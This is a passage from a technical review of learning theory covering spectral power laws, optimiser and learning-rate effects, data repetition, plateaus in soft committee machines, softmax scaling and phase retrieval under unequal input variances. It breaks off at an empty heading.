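### How far a nonlinear layer preserves the exponent

All of this assumes that a power law survives the passage through a real, nonlinear layer. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, proved that it does for polynomials. They take Gaussian inputs with α above 1, mix them with a Gaussian random matrix and apply a polynomial of degree p to each of the N results. With high probability, the j-th eigenvalue of the features is within constant factors of

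(log^(p−1)(j+1) / j)^α.

This holds for almost all of the N eigenvalues, up to j of order N/log^(p+1)(N). The rest also follow j^(-α), but with looser logarithmic factors. The features therefore have the same exponent as the inputs. The logarithms come from counting products, as in the quadratic kernel.

For p of 2 or more, the theorem requires the number of inputs d to be somewhat larger than N^(1/p). With a thousand inputs, a quadratic layer can therefore extend the power law to nearly a million features, whereas a linear layer can extend it only to a thousand. Maloney and colleagues had seen this extension with photographs and used a larger input space in its place.

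The logarithms again flatten a fitted slope. For inputs with α = 1.31 and quadratic or cubic activations, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu fitted a line to eigenvalues 11 to 200 and obtained exponents between 1.06 and 1.17. For a random teacher, the one-pass SGD exponent (α−1)/α is 0.24 at α = 1.31 but 0.09 at α = 1.1, so using the fitted slope instead of the limiting exponent would predict much slower learning.

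The theorem does not cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial, but the large eigenvalues in its computed spectrum also decayed with an exponent close to that of the inputs. Replacing Gaussian inputs with CIFAR-10 photographs that have the same covariance changed the ReLU eigenvalues by a few percent and the cubic ones by up to 30%. Each added random layer flattened the spectrum slightly more.

### Spectral bias in the data and in the optimiser

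Plain gradient descent reduces the weight error δ_k in direction k at the rate ηλ_k. If an optimiser multiplies the gradient in that direction by a factor P_k, the rate becomes ηP_kλ_k. With P_k = 1/λ_k, the student would learn every direction at the same speed, so spectral bias in training time would disappear even though the data had not changed.

Spectral bias in the number of examples is harder to remove. A classical lower bound for noisy labels implies that no method can guarantee an excess error that falls faster than n^(-(τ−1)/τ) for targets of this kind, and kernel regression with the best ridge already reaches this exponent. Multiplying by 1/λ_k also amplifies the noise in the directions where the signal is weakest. The popular optimisers apply this rescaling only partially.

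**signSGD** keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount η at each step. Theorists use it as a simplified version of Adam, the optimiser that trains most language models. Suppose the coordinates are the principal directions and label noise dominates the gradient. The gradient in direction k is then λ_kδ_k plus noise with a standard deviation proportional to √λ_k. Its sign is nearly random, with a slight bias proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio, √λ_k·δ_k. The average step therefore reduces δ_k at a rate proportional to √λ_k instead of λ_k. With α = 2, direction 100 takes 100 times as long to learn as direction 1, compared with 10,000 times for SGD.

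Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, showed that the error from unlearned signal falls as t^(-2r) under signSGD instead of t^(-r), where r = (τ−1)/α is the one-pass SGD exponent. However, the disturbance from each noisy step fades more slowly, as t^(-(2−2/α)) instead of t^(-(2−1/α)). The next table gives the resulting exponents for the excess error as a function of the number of examples, with a batch size of one and the best decaying learning rate.

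| Target | SGD | signSGD |
|---|---|---|
| τ at least α | (τ−1)/τ | (τ−1)/τ |
| τ between α/2 and α | (τ−1)/α | (τ−1)/τ |
| τ below α/2 | (τ−1)/α | 2(τ−1)/α |

signSGD needs fewer examples only if the target has more power in low-variance directions than a random teacher would give it. With α = 3 and τ = 2, halving the error takes eight times as many examples with SGD and four times as many with signSGD.

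For a random teacher, SGD and signSGD have the same exponents, but signSGD can use much larger batches. Wang and colleagues calculate the largest batch size that keeps the error close to its small-batch value. In this case, that size does not grow with the number of examples n under SGD, but grows as √n under signSGD. With a million examples, SGD would need on the order of a million consecutive steps and signSGD on the order of a thousand. The derivation replaces the discrete steps with a continuous random process. Simulations of this regression problem agreed with the results, and the signSGD formulas also described the effect of batch size in language-model training better than the SGD formulas did.

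**signSGD on random features.** The square-root effect depends on the coordinates. In the random-feature model, every feature mixes all the directions and the features have variances of the same order, so signSGD does little to even out the directions by treating each feature separately. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) analyses this case with noise-free labels.

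The remaining factor is the fixed step length. As the error E falls, the single-example gradients shrink in proportion to √E but the steps do not, so the effective learning rate grows as 1/√E. If u is the sum of the effective learning rate over all steps so far, then E is proportional to u^(-r), and u grows by an amount proportional to 1/√E per step. The number of steps t is therefore proportional to u^(1−r/2), and the error falls as t^(-2r/(2−r)). For a random teacher with α = 2, this raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.67.

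signSGD's gain in speed again comes with noise. SGD takes smaller steps as the error falls, so its scatter fades when the labels are noise-free. With a constant learning rate η, signSGD's scatter never fades and leaves an error of order η²N when α is above 1. Lowering η reduces that error but removes the gain in speed. Balancing the terms of Kim and colleagues' formula for a fixed compute budget C and the best constant η gives the two optimisers the same compute exponent whenever τ is at most 2α. Above 2α, scatter limits the decay of SGD's error to C^(-(2α−1)/(2α)), while signSGD's error falls as C^(-(τ−1)/τ), at least up to τ = 2α + 1. For α = 1.4 and τ = 3.5, the exponents are 0.64 for SGD and 0.71 for signSGD. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' conclusion that signSGD improves the compute exponent where SGD noise is the bottleneck. They also show that decaying the learning rate at the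 end of training improves signSGD's exponent when the spectrum is steep and the target is weakly aligned.

In *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling*, Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026) isolated the effect of step length by using normalised SGD, which divides the whole gradient by its length. This changes the overall speed of learning but not the relative speeds of the directions. With large batches, the length is that of the average gradient, which shrinks faster than √E because the student has already learned the directions with the largest eigenvalues. This length is proportional to u^(-(1+r)/2), and the same calculation gives an error of t^(-2r/(1−r)) for r below 1. For a random teacher with α = 2, the decay exponent rises from 0.5 to 2. At r = 1 the error falls exponentially.

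This acceleration ends when the growing effective learning rate reaches 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the features, because larger steps would make the weights diverge. Noise from small batches or a shortage of features can end it earlier. Once it ends, normalised SGD behaves like SGD with a constant learning rate. Lavie and colleagues observed both the acceleration and its end in experiments with image networks simplified to be linear in their weights.

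Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and sets all the singular values of its update to one. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along its natural axes, so Muon, unlike signSGD, does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If noise dominates the gradient, the natural axes on the input side are roughly the principal directions, and the singular values are proportional to √λ_k. Dividing by them leaves a rate that is again proportional to √λ_k. Wang and colleagues report that a separate 2026 analysis of least squares with a matrix of weights found this square-root effect for both Muon and signSGD. Muon's gain should then be similar to that of signSGD on well-chosen coordinates, with the same amplified noise in weak directions.

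**Momentum.** An optimiser with momentum adds a running average of past gradients to each step. The average usually covers a fixed number of steps, perhaps ten or a hundred. Gradients in slow directions hardly change over so few steps, so their average is nearly the same as the current gradient. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* that constant momentum with small batches amounts to SGD with a larger learning rate and does not improve the exponent.

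The exponent can improve if the memory grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it does in Nesterov's accelerated method from 1983. Without noise, this method learns direction k in a time proportional to 1/√λ_k, which doubles the exponent of the learning curve. With single-example gradients, the long memory accumulates noise, and the method diverges in the random-feature model. The remedy is to damp the momentum term so that it grows as t^(1−γ) instead of t. The effective learning rate then also grows roughly as t^(1−γ), and its sum up to step t grows roughly as t^(2−γ), so the exponent becomes about (2−γ)·r. The damped method reduces to Nesterov's at γ = 0 and to SGD at γ = 1. The best γ depends on the decay of the covariance spectrum.

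Ferbach and colleagues built this schedule into a variant of Adam and trained language models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. AdamW, the standard version, needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and the variant's advantage grew with model size when γ was 0.85. Muon also outperformed AdamW in these runs, but its advantage shrank as model size increased.

The next table compares the exponents in training time before noise or instability sets a limit.

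| Optimiser | Exponent | Random teacher, α = 2 | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | r | 0.5 | |
| signSGD, coordinates along principal directions | 2r | 1 | Slow fading of label noise |
| signSGD, random features | 2r/(2−r) | 0.67 | Scatter of order η²N |
| Normalised SGD, large batches | 2r/(1−r) | 2 | Largest stable learning rate |
| Damped momentum with growing memory | about (2−γ)·r | 0.75 for γ = 0.5 | Accumulated gradient noise |

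In every row, the student still learns high-variance directions before low-variance ones, an order determined by the data. The optimiser determines how long the student takes to get from one direction to the next.

### Learning-rate schedules

A large learning rate η speeds up learning in the slow directions, but with noisy labels it leaves a residual error proportional to η. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* treats the choice of η at every step as an optimal control problem. Its student uses the N strongest directions, and the target power in the other directions acts as additional label noise.

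With a constant learning rate over T steps, the excess error is of order (ηT)^(-r) + η. The best constant η shrinks as T grows, and the excess error falls as T^(-(τ−1)/(τ−1+α)). The best schedule improves this to

T^(-(τ−1)/max(τ, α)).

For a random teacher with α = 2, the exponent rises from 1/3 to 1/2. A learning rate that declines as a power of t from the start does no better than a constant one. To do better, the schedule must depend on when training will end.

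The shape of the best schedule depends on alignment. If τ is above α, the learning rate starts at a value proportional to T^(α/τ−1) and declines throughout as (1 − t/T)^(2α−1). If τ is below α, slow directions are the main problem, so the learning rate stays at the largest stable value for most of the run and drops only near the end. This final decline takes up a share of the run proportional to T^(-(α−τ)/(2α−1)). For α = 3 and τ = 2, making the run ten times as long reduces that share by about 37%. Practitioners already use a similar schedule, warmup-stable-decay, though the optimal schedule has no warmup.

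Simulations with 500 directions reproduced the exponents for τ = 3.5. The best schedule raised the exponent from 0.33 to 0.5 with α = 5, and from 0.56 to 0.71 with α = 2. With α = 2, where τ is above α, increasing the batch size during training further reduces the number of steps without needing more examples. In real networks, the best starting learning rate did not depend on the length of training for an image classifier, as for τ below α, but it did for small language models, as for τ above α.

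### When repeated examples are as good as new ones

When τ is below α, one-pass SGD runs out of examples before it has learned all that they could teach it about the slow directions. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, let the student draw repeatedly from the same n examples, with noisy labels and a decaying learning rate. For τ at most α, they prove that the excess error after t steps is of order

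N^(-(τ−1)) + t^(-(τ−1)/α),

as long as t is at most about n^(α/τ). Up to constant and logarithmic factors, this is the error of one-pass SGD after the same number of steps on fresh examples. Another pass is thus nearly as good as new data until the number of passes reaches about n^(α/τ−1).

Label noise sets the limit. It adds the usual error, the number of learned directions divided by the number of examples, which here is t^(1/α)/n. At t = n^(α/τ), this equals the error from directions not yet learned. The best excess error is then n^(-(τ−1)/τ), if the student has enough features that its error floor does not matter.

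With α = 3 and τ = 2, the number of useful passes grows as √n, so about 100 passes would be useful with 10,000 examples. These passes raise the error exponent from 1/3 to 1/2, and signSGD reaches 1/2 in a single pass on suitable coordinates. Repeated passes and signSGD both make more progress in the slow directions from the same examples. For a random teacher, the number of useful passes does not grow with n, and repetition can improve the error by at most a constant factor. If τ is above α, one pass with the best schedule already reaches the optimal exponent.

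Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, obtained sharper constants for a simpler problem, with a finite number of directions whose eigenvalues all stay above a fixed positive value. They ask how many times larger a fresh dataset would have to be for one pass to match K passes over n examples. At the best constant learning rate, the answer is K while K is well below log n. For K well above log n, it levels off at

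(average eigenvalue / smallest eigenvalue) · (log n)/4.

For a million isotropic examples, the limit is about 3.5. It rises to about 35 if the average eigenvalue is ten times the smallest, so repetition is more worthwhile when the variances are unequal. The proof assumes that K grows no faster than n^0.1, which exceeds log n only when n is above 10^15, so it establishes the plateau only for enormous datasets.

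Part of the benefit also arises because the constant learning rate makes the single pass less efficient than it could be. With a decaying learning rate, one pass comes within a constant factor of the best possible error, and the log n factor disappears.

Yan and colleagues also trained language models on up to 200 billion repeated tokens. Early repetitions were worth almost as much as new text, and the number of passes at which the benefit levelled off grew in proportion to log n. A 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over a text collection are nearly as good as new text, and in its fitted formula the value of repetition does not depend on the size of the collection. In both the theory and Yan and colleagues' runs, however, larger collections can safely be repeated more times.

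## Two-layer networks that must tell the teacher's hidden units apart

The theory so far covers students that are linear in their trained weights. A network that trains its first layer must also learn the weighted sum of the inputs that each of the teacher's hidden units responds to, using a separate unit of its own for each sum. The test error can stall for a long time until the student's units begin to learn different sums. Unequal input variances shorten this stall but slow the learning that follows.

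### The soft committee machine

Theorists study this problem with the soft committee machine, a two-layer network in which only the first layer learns and the output weights are fixed. Hidden unit i of the student has a weight vector J_i and computes the sum u_i = J_i·x/√d from an input x with d components. The student applies a smooth S-shaped function g to each u_i and adds the results with equal weights. The usual choice is g(u) = erf(u/√2), which rises from −1 to 1 and gives closed-form expressions for the averages that the theory needs. The teacher is a network of the same kind, with M hidden units, random weight vectors B_n and sums v_n = B_n·x/√d. In most of the work described here, the student also has M hidden units and trains by one-pass SGD.

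With isotropic inputs, the test error goes through three phases. It first falls quickly, while every student unit moves towards the same average of the teacher's weight vectors. It then plateaus while the student units are nearly identical. During this plateau, small differences left from the random initial weights grow exponentially until each student unit begins to match a particular teacher unit. Physicists call this step specialisation. From then on, the error falls exponentially.

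In *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik attribute the plateau to a symmetry: exchanging two hidden units leaves the output unchanged. Identical units receive identical gradients, so gradient descent can enlarge an existing difference between them but cannot create one. The error stalled in the same way when they trained a student with ten hidden units and 150 inputs repeatedly on a fixed set of 7,500 isotropic examples, so the plateau is not limited to training that uses each example only once.

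A student on the plateau has learned little more than the linear part of the teacher. Because erf is nearly linear around zero, a linear function of the inputs explains about 95% of the variance in the teacher's output. For isotropic inputs, the formulas of Worschech and Rosenow accordingly give a plateau at 3.5% of the initial error for M = 2 and 4.5% for large M. Only the small nonlinear remainder of the labels distinguishes one teacher unit from another. *Neural networks* (2023), a review chapter, likewise notes that committee machines trained on too few examples behave like linear models.

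For isotropic inputs, Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021) found in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning for Soft Committee Machines* that the length of the plateau grows in proportion to the number of student units, while its height stays the same. Raising the learning rate in the same proportion cancels the delay.

### From individual weights to overlaps

A student with 40 hidden units and 512 inputs has 20,480 weights, too many to follow one by one. But for Gaussian inputs, the sums u_i and v_n are jointly Gaussian, so the average error depends only on their variances and covariances. These are called overlaps in the physics literature:

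- Q_ij, the average of u_i·u_j, compares two student units.
- R_in, the average of u_i·v_n, compares a student unit with a teacher unit.
- T_nm, the average of v_n·v_m, compares two teacher units and never changes.

On the plateau, all the R_in are nearly equal. After specialisation, each student unit has a large overlap with one teacher unit and small overlaps with the others.

For isotropic inputs, R_in is J_i·B_n/d. An SGD step adds a multiple of the current input x to J_i, so R_in changes by a multiple of x·B_n, which is v_n up to a constant. The average change therefore depends only on the overlaps. When d is large, the random fluctuations average out, and the overlaps follow a closed set of differential equations. For two hidden units there are seven equations, three for Q and four for R. The review credits this analysis to Saad and Solla and to Biehl and Schwarze in 1995.

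Unequal variances break the closure. If C is the covariance matrix, R_in becomes J_i·CB_n/d. A step along x now changes it by a multiple of x·CB_n, which differs from v_n, and the covariance of this new quantity with u_i is proportional to J_i·C²B_n. The equations therefore involve overlaps weighted by powers of the eigenvalues,

R_in^(l) = (1/d) · Σ_k λ_k^l · J_ik · B_nk,

where J_ik and B_nk are the weights in principal direction k. The rate of change of R^(1) depends on R^(2), that of R^(2) depends on R^(3), and so on. The same happens to Q.

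The Cayley-Hamilton theorem ends this chain. It says that every square matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation, and for a covariance matrix each distinct eigenvalue needs to appear in the equation only once. With L distinct eigenvalues, C^L is therefore a combination of lower powers of C. For L = 2, for example,

R^(2) = (λ_1 + λ_2) · R^(1) − λ_1·λ_2 · R^(0).

L orders of overlaps are then enough, which is equivalent to tracking one overlap for each group of directions with the same variance. Worschech and Rosenow count 2M²L equations, which is 16 for M = L = 2 but about 1.6 million for M = 40 and L = 512. The high-order overlaps also grow faster than exponentially with L, so solving the equations numerically requires extra precision even for small L. For large L, the evidence comes from direct simulations of SGD.

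### Which spectra hide the plateau

Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, derived these equations for correlated inputs to find out why plateaus, familiar from the 1990s, seldom appear in modern practice. Their main theoretical result is that the learning dynamics depend on the inputs only through the distribution of the covariance eigenvalues. This result takes the initial overlaps and the overlaps between teacher units as given. When the weights are random and many input dimensions share each distinct eigenvalue, these overlaps also approach values determined by the eigenvalues.

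Yoshida and Okada do not require Gaussian inputs, because a sum of many contributions of similar size is nearly Gaussian. Under a steep power law, however, a few directions dominate each sum, so their result is most reliable when the inputs themselves are Gaussian.

They first checked the equations against a direct SGD run on inputs with three distinct variances, which they matched closely. They then solved the equations for two student units and two teacher units, varying the eigenvalues in two ways.

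With isotropic inputs, reducing the common variance μ made the plateau longer but also lower, and therefore harder to notice. Its length grew faster than 1/μ, which is how the learning time of a linear network grows. In Worschech and Rosenow's later formula, the time needed to leave the plateau grows as 1/μ³ for small μ, because erf is then almost linear and the teacher's units are hard to distinguish. For M = 2, reducing μ from 1 to 0.1 lengthens this time about 260-fold.

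**Wider spread of variances.** Yoshida and Okada next gave half the directions a variance above 1 and the other half a variance equally far below 1. The plateau shortened as the gap between the two variances widened. This test covers only mild anisotropy. With a mean eigenvalue of 1, the mean squared eigenvalue cannot exceed 2 here, whereas it is about 205 for a power law with α = 2 and 512 directions.

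Yoshida and Okada conclude that small and dispersed eigenvalues make the plateau hard to notice. Dispersion lets the student leave the plateau sooner, while small eigenvalues keep it there longer but at a lower error. Yoshida and Okada suggest that training on MNIST digits, whose average eigenvalue is about 0.11, may involve a plateau too low to see. Training on the Iris flower measurements, whose average eigenvalue is about 16, does produce visible plateaus.

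### The time needed to leave the plateau

Worschech and Rosenow calculated how fast the student units separate. They start from the state in which all student units are identical, add small differences and keep only the terms proportional to those differences. Most kinds of difference die out or stay constant, but one grows as e^(t/τ). Here t is the number of examples divided by the number of inputs d, and τ is the escape time. If the teacher's units are uncorrelated and each v_n has variance 1,

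τ = (π/2η) · √(2M−1) · (2M+1)^(3/2) / m, with m = Σ_k p_k·λ_k.

The learning rate is η, the average eigenvalue is 1, and p_k is now the share of the variance of v_n that comes from direction k. For large M, the escape time is close to 2πM²/(ηm).

The factor m is the average eigenvalue weighted by target power. High-variance directions contribute more to m for two reasons. The student's weights change faster along them, and each change has a larger effect on the overlap. With a random teacher, p_k is proportional to λ_k, so m is the mean squared eigenvalue. For α = 2, the first direction contributes 92% of m. The student units therefore separate first along the strongest directions, which is a form of spectral bias in training time.

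The published scaling τ ∼ M²/(ηL) follows from this formula. In Worschech and Rosenow's set-up, L distinct eigenvalues follow a power law, and each applies to d/L directions. Because the average eigenvalue stays at 1, the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to L, and so does m, which is about 0.4L for α = 2. L affects τ only because a larger L concentrates the variance in a smaller fraction of the directions.

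For a random teacher, m also equals d/R_0, where R_0 is the effective rank of the whole spectrum, which also measures how well a spectrum absorbs label noise. One escape time then takes about 2πM²R_0/η examples, so the effective rank replaces the number of inputs. The next table applies the formula to 512 directions.

| Input spectrum | Effective rank R_0 | Reduction in escape time, random teacher | Reduction in escape time, target with τ = 2 |
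|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 512 | none | none |
| Power law, α = 1.25 | 10.5 | 49-fold | 96-fold |
| Power law, α = 2 | 2.5 | 205-fold | 205-fold |
| Power law, α = 3 | 1.4 | 360-fold | 269-fold |
| Exponential, c = 0.5 | 4.1 | 125-fold | 149-fold |

In the heading of the last column, τ is the target exponent, not the escape time, and p_k decays as k^(-2) whatever the input spectrum. A steeper power law in the input spectrum shortens the escape even when the target stays the same, whereas it slowed learning for a linear student with a fixed target. The difference arises because the student units can separate along a few strong directions before the student learns the weak ones. Worschech and Rosenow tested the formula only with random teachers.

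The whole plateau lasts several escape times, because the initial differences are small. Worschech and Rosenow adapted a heuristic formula from earlier work on isotropic inputs, in which the length is

τ · (constant + ln(√d/σ)),

where σ is the typical size of the student's initial weights. For M = 4, ten distinct eigenvalues, 7,000 inputs, η = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, they estimated an escape time of about 239 and a plateau of about 2,750. The plateau thus lasts about 19 million examples. The constant is not a pure prediction, since they estimated it partly from numerical solutions of the same equations. Yoshida and Okada saw the effect of d directly: the plateau was slightly longer with 10^7 inputs than with 10^5, because random initial weights in higher dimensions start closer to the symmetric state.

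Simulations showed the expected trends. With α = 1.25 and 512 distinct eigenvalues, plateaus lengthened as the number of hidden units grew. With six hidden units and 500 inputs, they shortened as L grew. Each comparison used a single random draw of teacher and student weights, so the results illustrate the scaling but do not measure its exponents. In another series with M = 2, α = 2 and 1,024 inputs, the plateau disappeared once L was large enough.

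The formulas are also approximate. They keep only first-order terms in the learning rate, which removes the scatter of individual SGD steps, and they assume that the student and teacher have the same number of units and that every pair of teacher units has the same overlap. Random teachers depart strongly from the equal-overlap assumption when the spectrum is steep. With α = 2 and all eigenvalues distinct, the overlap between two random teacher units has a standard deviation of about 0.63, compared with an average variance of 1 for each unit, and adding more inputs does not reduce it. If two teacher units are similar in the strongest directions, the student takes longer to tell them apart, so the height and length of the plateau vary from one teacher to the next.

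The choice of g may also matter. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) studies the equilibrium states of these networks rather than how they change during training. With S-shaped units, specialisation sets in abruptly as the training set grows, and unspecialised states can persist beyond that point. With ReLU units, specialisation sets in gradually. Plateau lengths derived for erf may therefore not carry over to ReLU networks.

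### A slower finish

Once each student unit has aligned with a different teacher unit, Worschech and Rosenow approximate the equations again, now around the point where student and teacher match exactly, assuming the teacher units are uncorrelated. The error becomes a sum of exponentials with two decay rates per eigenvalue, proportional to (2 − √3)·λ_k and (2 + √3)·λ_k. The slower rate is about 0.1·ηλ_k/M, compared with 2ηλ_k for a linear student. With M = 40 hidden units, reducing the error in a given direction by a given proportion therefore takes about 800 times as long.

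Both rates are proportional to λ_k, so the argument for the linear student applies again if the remaining error is spread similarly over the directions. With a power-law spectrum, the late error should fall as t^(-(α−1)/α) instead of exponentially. Worschech and Rosenow do not prove this exponent for the nonlinear network. The coefficients in their sum must be computed numerically, and they compared the formula with solutions of the overlap equations for at most nine distinct eigenvalues.

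The evidence for the power law itself comes from simulations. Worschech and Rosenow trained students with K = M = 40 hidden units on N = L = 512 inputs, each with a different variance, using a learning rate of 0.01 and initial weights of size 10^(-6). They averaged the error over ten initialisations. For each spectral exponent they tried, the late error followed a power law with the predicted exponent.

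The number of hidden units thus changes the speed of the late phase but apparently not its exponent. Since the teachers were random, the exponent again depends on both the input spectrum and the target. Unequal variances let the student identify the teacher's units early, mainly from the strongest directions. The student then spends most of its training learning the weights in the weak directions, whereas with isotropic inputs it would converge exponentially at this stage.

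### A power law from class boundaries

In the regression problems above, the power laws come from the spectrum and the target, but classification can produce a power law even with isotropic inputs. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* analyses a one-layer student that computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the student assigns to the correct class.

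Such a student never finishes learning, because a probability reaches 1 only when the scores are infinitely far apart. Late in training, its scores are D times the teacher's scores plus random errors of variance Δ, apart from a shift common to all classes that has no effect on the probabilities. The factor D keeps growing, but more and more slowly:

1. An input contributes noticeably to learning only if the teacher's two highest scores differ by about 1/D or less. For all other inputs, the student already assigns the correct class a probability close to 1.
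2. These inputs lie in thin layers along the boundaries between classes. Their share of all inputs is proportional to 1/D.
3. Each of them increases D by an amount proportional to the gap between the two scores, which is also of order 1/D.

D therefore grows at a rate proportional to 1/D², so D³ is proportional to time t and D grows as t^(1/3). The loss is of order 1 inside the layers and negligible elsewhere, so it falls as 1/D, or t^(-1/3).

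The classification error also falls as t^(-1/3), but for a different reason. The student chooses the wrong class only where its random errors outweigh D times the gap, which happens in a layer of width √Δ/D. With a constant learning rate, the noise of single-example steps keeps Δ at a fixed level, so the error is proportional to 1/D and halving it takes eight times as many examples. Without that noise, the loss would still follow the one-third law, but the classification error would fall faster than any power of t. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* had derived the law for the loss using a student whose scores are exactly proportional to the teacher's. Such a student makes no classification errors, so that derivation does not cover how they decline.

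Noise limits the classification error, so the error falls faster when the learning rate declines during training. If the learning rate falls as t^(-γ), with γ between 0 and 1, the error falls as t^(-(2+γ)/6) and the loss as t^(-(1−γ)/3). At a constant learning rate both exponents are 0.33, while at γ = 0.5 the error's is 0.42 and the loss's is 0.17. Someone who tracked only the loss would therefore conclude that the schedule had made training worse. Simulations with three classes and 500 isotropic inputs agreed with the predicted exponents and, at a constant learning rate, with the predicted size of the error.

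The theory assumes isotropic inputs, and the paper tests this assumption with 200 Gaussian inputs whose variances are (10/(10+i))^α for i from 0 to 199. Steeper spectra lengthened the early phase, but the error's later decline remained consistent with the one-third law. The spectrum therefore seems to affect when the error starts to follow the law without changing the exponent.

This test is mild because at α = 1 the largest variance is only 21 times the smallest, so the network has time to learn even the weakest directions. The design also fixes the largest variance at 1, so a steeper spectrum makes the inputs smaller overall. The total variance is 200 for isotropic inputs, 31 for α = 1 and 10 for α = 2. This difference may explain part of the longer early phase.

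A much longer tail of weak directions could hide the one-third law. The same paper considers a student that learns many separate subtasks, where the k-th occurs with frequency proportional to k^(-ν). The total error then falls as t^(-min(1/3, (ν−1)/ν)). The second exponent is the linear student's (α−1)/α with ν in place of α, and it is the smaller of the two when ν is below 1.5. The rare subtasks then determine the overall learning curve, although the error on each subtask still follows the one-third law. The paper does not derive a corresponding rule for power-law input variances. If the analogy holds, the error for inputs with α below 1.5 and a very large number of directions would fall with the spectrum's exponent, (α−1)/α, for most of training.

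## Finding a hidden direction when input variances are unequal

A student with a single hidden unit has no interchangeable units, but it can still plateau if the labels depend nonlinearly on one hidden direction and the student's random starting weights barely overlap with that direction. Unequal input variances shorten this plateau if the variance along the hidden direction is high, and lengthen it if that variance is low.

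### Phase retrieval

In phase retrieval, the label is the square of a projection, y = (w*·x)². The name comes from imaging, where detectors record the intensity of light but not its phase. The student predicts (w·x)² and has to find w*, which it can do only up to a sign because w* and −w* give the same labels.

For Gaussian inputs, the average squared error depends on two numbers: the variance s of the student's projection w·x, and its covariance u with the teacher's projection w*·x. If the teacher's projection has variance 1, Braun and colleagues show that the loss is

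L = 3s² − 2s + 3 − 4u².

Apart from a constant, the teacher affects the loss only through u². The slope of u² is zero at u = 0, so the gradient there contains no information about w*. With isotropic inputs, a random start is close to u = 0 because the correlation between the two projections is only about 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. The loss has no false minima, but it has a saddle point wherever u = 0 and s = 1/3, and learning can stall nearby.

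### Why two equations become infinitely many

Braun and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent on the average loss with very small steps. Time t is then the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The weight in principal direction k changes at the rate

dw_k/dt = 4λ_k·(1 − 3s)·w_k + 8λ_k·u·w*_k.

The first term adjusts the size of the student's weights, and the second pulls them towards the teacher's. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the equations for u and s form a closed pair. If the eigenvalues differ, the equations also involve overlaps weighted by ever higher powers of the eigenvalues, as in the soft committee machine.

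With d distinct eigenvalues, this chain would end after d orders, but that is no simpler than following the d weights. Braun and colleagues instead treat the chain as infinite and reduce it to a single integral equation for u, in which the growth of u depends on its past values. While s is small, u grows as e^(gt), where g is the solution above 4λ_1 of

8 · Σ_k λ_k²·w*_k² / (g − 4λ_k) = 1.

### Fast escape, slow convergence

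For power-law inputs with α above 1, the analysis divides learning into three phases:

1. **Escape.** The covariance u grows exponentially from about 1/√d to a fixed size, in a time proportional to log d.
2. **Convergence of u and s.** The variance s passes 1/3 and stays above it, and both numbers approach 1. They come within ε of 1 in a time of at most order ε^(-2α/(α−1))·log(1/ε), which does not depend on d unless ε is very small.
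3. **Learning the tail.** Each remaining weight approaches the teacher's at a rate of 8λ_k, independently of the others, as in a linear student.

The log d in the escape time comes from the small starting weights. Braun and colleagues assume that s starts at order 1/d, so the correlation u/√s is of order 1 from the beginning. Two random projections of power-law inputs are already correlated because a few strong directions dominate both. With isotropic inputs, the correlation starts near zero, so the student also has to find the right direction.

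The paper measures recovery by the mean squared weight error, which counts every direction equally, whatever its variance. This error hardly changes in the first two phases, when the student has learned only a few directions. After a further time t in the third phase, the share of the error that has disappeared is about

Γ(1 − 1/α) · (16λ_1·t)^(1/α) / d.

This share is proportional to the number of directions learned, and it grows as a power law with exponent 1/α until that number is comparable to d. The weight error stays near its starting value for a long time and eventually falls exponentially, rather than as a power law.

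The next table applies these formulas to 1,000 directions with a total variance of 1 and teacher weights of equal magnitude.

| Inputs | Time for u to grow tenfold during escape | Time to halve the weight error in the last phase |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 192 | 43 or less |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 0.8 | about 900 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 0.42 | about 12,600 |
| Power law, α = 3 | 0.26 | about 4.5 million |

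The paper's title, *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, refers to this trade-off. The student learns quickly at first because of the high-variance directions, but it then has to learn hundreds of directions with almost no variance.

The loss L weights each direction by its variance, and late in training it is about four times the target power that the student has not yet learned. By the argument used for the linear student, L should then fall as t^(-(α−1)/α) with a random teacher. This is slower than the exponential decay with isotropic inputs, but it speeds up as the spectrum steepens. The same argument implies that u and s come within ε of 1 in a time of order ε^(-α/(α−1)), so the bound for the second phase is probably loose. At α = 2, shrinking the gap tenfold takes up to 10,000 times as long under the bound, but about 100 times as long by this argument.

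Simulations with 10,000 inputs and α = 2 showed all three phases. In simulations with 1,000 inputs, u grew sooner for steeper spectra. To test the last phase, Braun and colleagues compared the weight error in a 300-input simulation with the simplified equation for that phase, starting when u reached 0.9. They report that the comparison confirmed the approximation. It checks the shape of the curve but does not measure the exponent 1/α separately. In an earlier version of the paper, they also varied the number of inputs from 500 to 5,000. This made a difference only once u was close to 1, and the difference appeared later for steeper spectra.

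The theorems cover gradient flow, so they give training times rather than numbers of examples. One-pass SGD with noisy labels went through the same phases in simulations, with larger fluctuations for steeper spectra.

### Information carried only by phases

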